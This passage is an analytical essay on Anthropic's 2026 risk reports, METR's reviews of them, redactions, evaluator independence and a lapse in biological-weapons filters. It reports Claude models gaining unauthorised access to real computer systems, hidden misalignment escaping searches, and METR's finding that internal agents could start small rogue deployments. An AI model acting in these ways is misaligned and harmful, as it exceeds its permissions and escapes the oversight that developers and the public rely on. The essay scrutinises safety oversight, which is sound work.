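This layout lets a critic dispute one claim at a time. But nobody can multiply "low" by "low", and people interpret such words very differently. Suppose we measure harm as a fraction of a full catastrophe. The expected harm in the top row is then at most 1/10,000 of a catastrophe if "low" means 1 in 100, and at most 1/100 if it means 1 in 10.

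Much of the argument depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to be able to misbehave seriously without anyone noticing. For example, Anthropic argues that earlier models were trained in similar ways and showed no severe pervasive misalignment, but this is reassuring only if staff would have noticed such misalignment.

An invented case shows how much depends on this. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and a search finds nothing. If the search would catch such a fault 95% of the time, the chance of a fault falls to about 0.6%:

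0.1 × 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 0.6%

If the search would catch a fault only half the time, the chance that the model has one is still about 5%. A model that can hide a fault from a search can probably also get past some safeguards. If the chance that safeguards fail is 30% in the first case and 60% in the second, the combined chance that a fault exists and the safeguards fail rises from about 0.17% to 3.2%, a 19-fold increase. An error in Claim 1 would therefore affect several ratings at once. Three of the four main limitations Anthropic lists for its analysis concern misbehaviour that its tests might miss.

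The argument also depends on Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient". Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, essentially the same eight as in February, including sabotage of safety research, escape from the company's control, and interference in other AI companies or governments. Anthropic defends the list by saying that its staff looked hard for other pathways and found none that added much risk. Because such a search can miss pathways, it does not prove that the list is complete.

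Anthropic raised its overall misalignment rating from "very low" in February to "low" in August because of recent incidents in which AI models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic did this even though it thought its formal arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". This was a sensible response to evidence that the arguments might be missing something, but it means that a reader cannot work out the overall rating from the claims in them.

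### METR's reviews

In May 2026 METR reviewed the February section on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its "very low" rating. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the risk, well before it could automate research completely.

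METR still agreed with Anthropic's risk rating, because its own tests since the model's release had shown that the model could not do research and development unaided in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported otherwise. If METR had relied only on Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed.

The next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came in October and covered the August section on misalignment. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. But the reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

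If the same methods would give a rating of "low" whether the risk was low or moderate, the rating should barely change anyone's estimate of the risk. The argument that risk is low because models have limited abilities also weakens as models improve. The review appeared more than three months after the date the report covered, so a decision about Anthropic's newest models needed a fresh assessment.

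METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress compared with the period before AI assistance.

Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read a private version, which was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly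 two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

METR's own estimates are too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be meaningful. Most of its team judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Their main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9, while other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's baseline also differs from Anthropic's, because staff already used AI tools during that period. A report that said only which side of the threshold the company was on would omit both the uncertainty and the difference in baselines.

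### Access, redactions and independence

METR's access has grown, but Anthropic has kept some control over what the public can read. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February report, also drew on evidence from an earlier review, including answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages missing from a public report. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) carried out a preliminary assessment under an unpaid agreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) involved much deeper access. The table compares the terms.

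| Assessment | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days of access | Could review and edit the summary, which METR then approved |
| Misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal version of the August report | Could veto the review or redact any of it, but made no redactions |
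| Research acceleration, November | Scores for unreleased models, measurements from training runs and interviews with staff | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In November METR had the right to say where redactions mattered to its conclusions. It said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to develop AI faster. That reason has some force, since faster AI development is the risk under review. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and an outsider cannot tell how much of the redacted text each reason would justify.

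Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the problem starts before the redactions. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too general for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the investigators' work. The November assessment fell well short of that standard, although METR did describe what it could not show.

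Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR is independent at all. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. It refuses payment from developers but accepts free use of their models. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme financed by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. METR told the press that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time.

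Under the standard in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accountants who audit banks must meet stricter rules on personal ties. The damaging criticisms METR published in May, October and November count somewhat in its favour. But METR endorsed Anthropic's overall conclusion each time, so the reviews do not show what would happen if METR concluded that the risk was unacceptable. METR also cannot enforce the law, unlike the Californian inspectors whose visits reduced injuries.

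Anthropic also had Claude Mythos 5 review a draft of the August misalignment section, using internal messages, documents and code. According to The Next Web, the review described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticized Anthropic for redacting an important incident that the company could have described in general terms. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair, but did not fully address them before publication. The model could consult records that outsiders rarely see, but its review is weak evidence for the report's conclusion because the section was assessing whether the model itself could be trusted.

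### What followed the higher rating

Anthropic changed several practices around the time of the August report. The table gives the most direct cause that the published record supports.

| Date in 2026 | What changed | Most direct cause |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic raised its misalignment rating | Incidents in cybersecurity tests |
| August | It changed its alignment and security practices | The same kind of incidents |
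| August | It found a fourth incident involving its own models | Preparing material for METR |
| October | It gave METR staff access similar to an employee's | A public commitment in September |
| November | It declared that it had met its acceleration threshold | Expected progress, possibly also METR's review |

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The risk report came out on 14 August. On 31 August Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described changes made over the previous month and presented them as a response to the incidents. Cotra notes that after a wave of such incidents, both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks well.

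The incidents therefore probably caused both the new rating and the new practices. The rating may still have helped. Claude's review of the draft described the decision to raise the rating as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior staff on both sides. Writing the report forced them to have that argument. De Bakker and colleagues also found that such discussion was the main benefit of risk management in software projects. But nobody has identified a safeguard that Anthropic adopted, or a model that it held back, because the rating was "low" instead of "very low".

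External review had a clearer effect, because preparing for it exposed an error in Anthropic's search for incidents. Anthropic had found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' activity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while assembling material for METR, an outside reviewer, staff noticed that the search had missed some relevant transcripts. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity.

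The November declaration is harder to interpret. Five days after METR published its acceleration assessment, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on observations of current ones. Its policy covers expected as well as observed acceleration, so it could make the declaration without accepting that the July models had crossed the threshold.

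METR's findings may have influenced the timing. The filing may have too, since a company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to tell investors about such things. The declaration changed how Anthropic classifies its progress, which is different from a decision to train or release models more slowly.

Anthropic can also change the thresholds. Its threshold for new types of biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups. In August the company changed it to cover AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said its models might give such groups significant help but did not meet the new threshold. There may be good technical reasons for the new wording, but a threshold constrains a developer much less if the developer can raise it as its models approach it.

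### The biological-weapons filters

The August report also revealed that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not cover its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the records that would have alerted staff to suspicious requests.

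Anthropic later searched the conversations with an AI model and flagged 1,197 as high-risk. Its own teams had produced 757 of these, and most of the others came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but it now thinks other similar problems are more likely.

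The Next Web does not say how Anthropic discovered the gap, so there is no public evidence that the reporting process found it. The February report missed the gap, which was still open then, and Anthropic later acknowledged that it had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The company had fixed the problem by the time of the August report. In April, an outside tip had revealed a separate incident on the same platforms, in which a few contractors used models without permission. Investigating the tip might have exposed the missing filters, but The Next Web does not connect the two events.

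The reporting process made Anthropic correct its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and the company told the public why. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) credits the company with revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. Anthropic said it published the information partly so that other developers could check for the same mistake.

The gap also shows why a risk report has to cover more than tests of a safeguard. Suppose filters stop 99% of the dangerous requests they examine, but 5% of dangerous requests never reach them. About 6% of dangerous requests then get through, compared with 1% in tests of the filters. The February report had a section on the filters and another on access controls, but a complete list of the places where people could use the models would have been more useful in this case.

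### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the four-company report

OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie their safeguards to capability thresholds rather than an overall rating of risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, defines "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. An internal group reviews reports on capabilities and safeguards and advises the company's leaders, who decide.

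The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment. When a model reaches certain levels, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. For some advanced AI research capabilities, it also does this before large-scale internal use.

| | Anthropic's risk reports | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
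|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | The company's activities as a whole | Usually one model or product | Usually one model |
| Form of the conclusion | A verbal rating for each type of catastrophe | Whether the model has reached High or Critical | Whether the model has reached a critical level |
| Direct consequence | A judgement about whether to continue | Required safeguards | A safety case review |

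A threshold is linked more directly to a decision than a rating is. Anthropic and OpenAI both acted in 2025 without first having to settle on a probability of an attack. In May, Anthropic introduced its biological-weapons filters because it could not rule out that a new model needed them. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and added safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

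But a threshold only requires staff to install a safeguard. The eleven-month gap was in a safeguard that Anthropic had installed because of a threshold, and an assessment of the model's abilities would never have revealed it. A report on the whole company could have revealed the gap if it had covered the feedback platforms.

Developers have also loosened their commitments. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that an industry scorecard gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+ each for existential safety, meaning credible controls against catastrophe. The scorecard's expert panel complained that leading companies had weakened or abandoned promises to pause when their models approached dangerous levels. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for instance, allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The grades reflect the panel's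 opinions, but if a developer weakens or abandons its promise to pause, even an accurate risk assessment may have no effect.

The companies are hard to compare when each chooses its own questions. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, an outside group, instead assessed four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined whether AI agents used inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. METR tested internal models and considered whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity.

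The report's main finding, according to URIBurner's summary, *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), is that agents at the time could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but not one that would have been hard to shut down. This is compatible with Anthropic's February rating of "very low but not negligible", because a small deployment is far from a catastrophe. A security manager can learn much more from the finding than from the rating, because it specifies what the agents could and could not yet do. The finding covers only part of the risk, since METR did not assess whether agents could undermine human control more indirectly.

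The companies could choose which of their non-public evidence METR published, but Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement, indicates that they did not control METR's conclusions. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing important to those conclusions. That is a much better result than the November assessment's, perhaps because evidence about rogue agents is less useful to competitors than evidence about how to speed up research. METR also wrote a private report for each company. Any of the four may have changed its practices after reading its report, but outsiders cannot tell whether the report led to the change unless the company discloses this.
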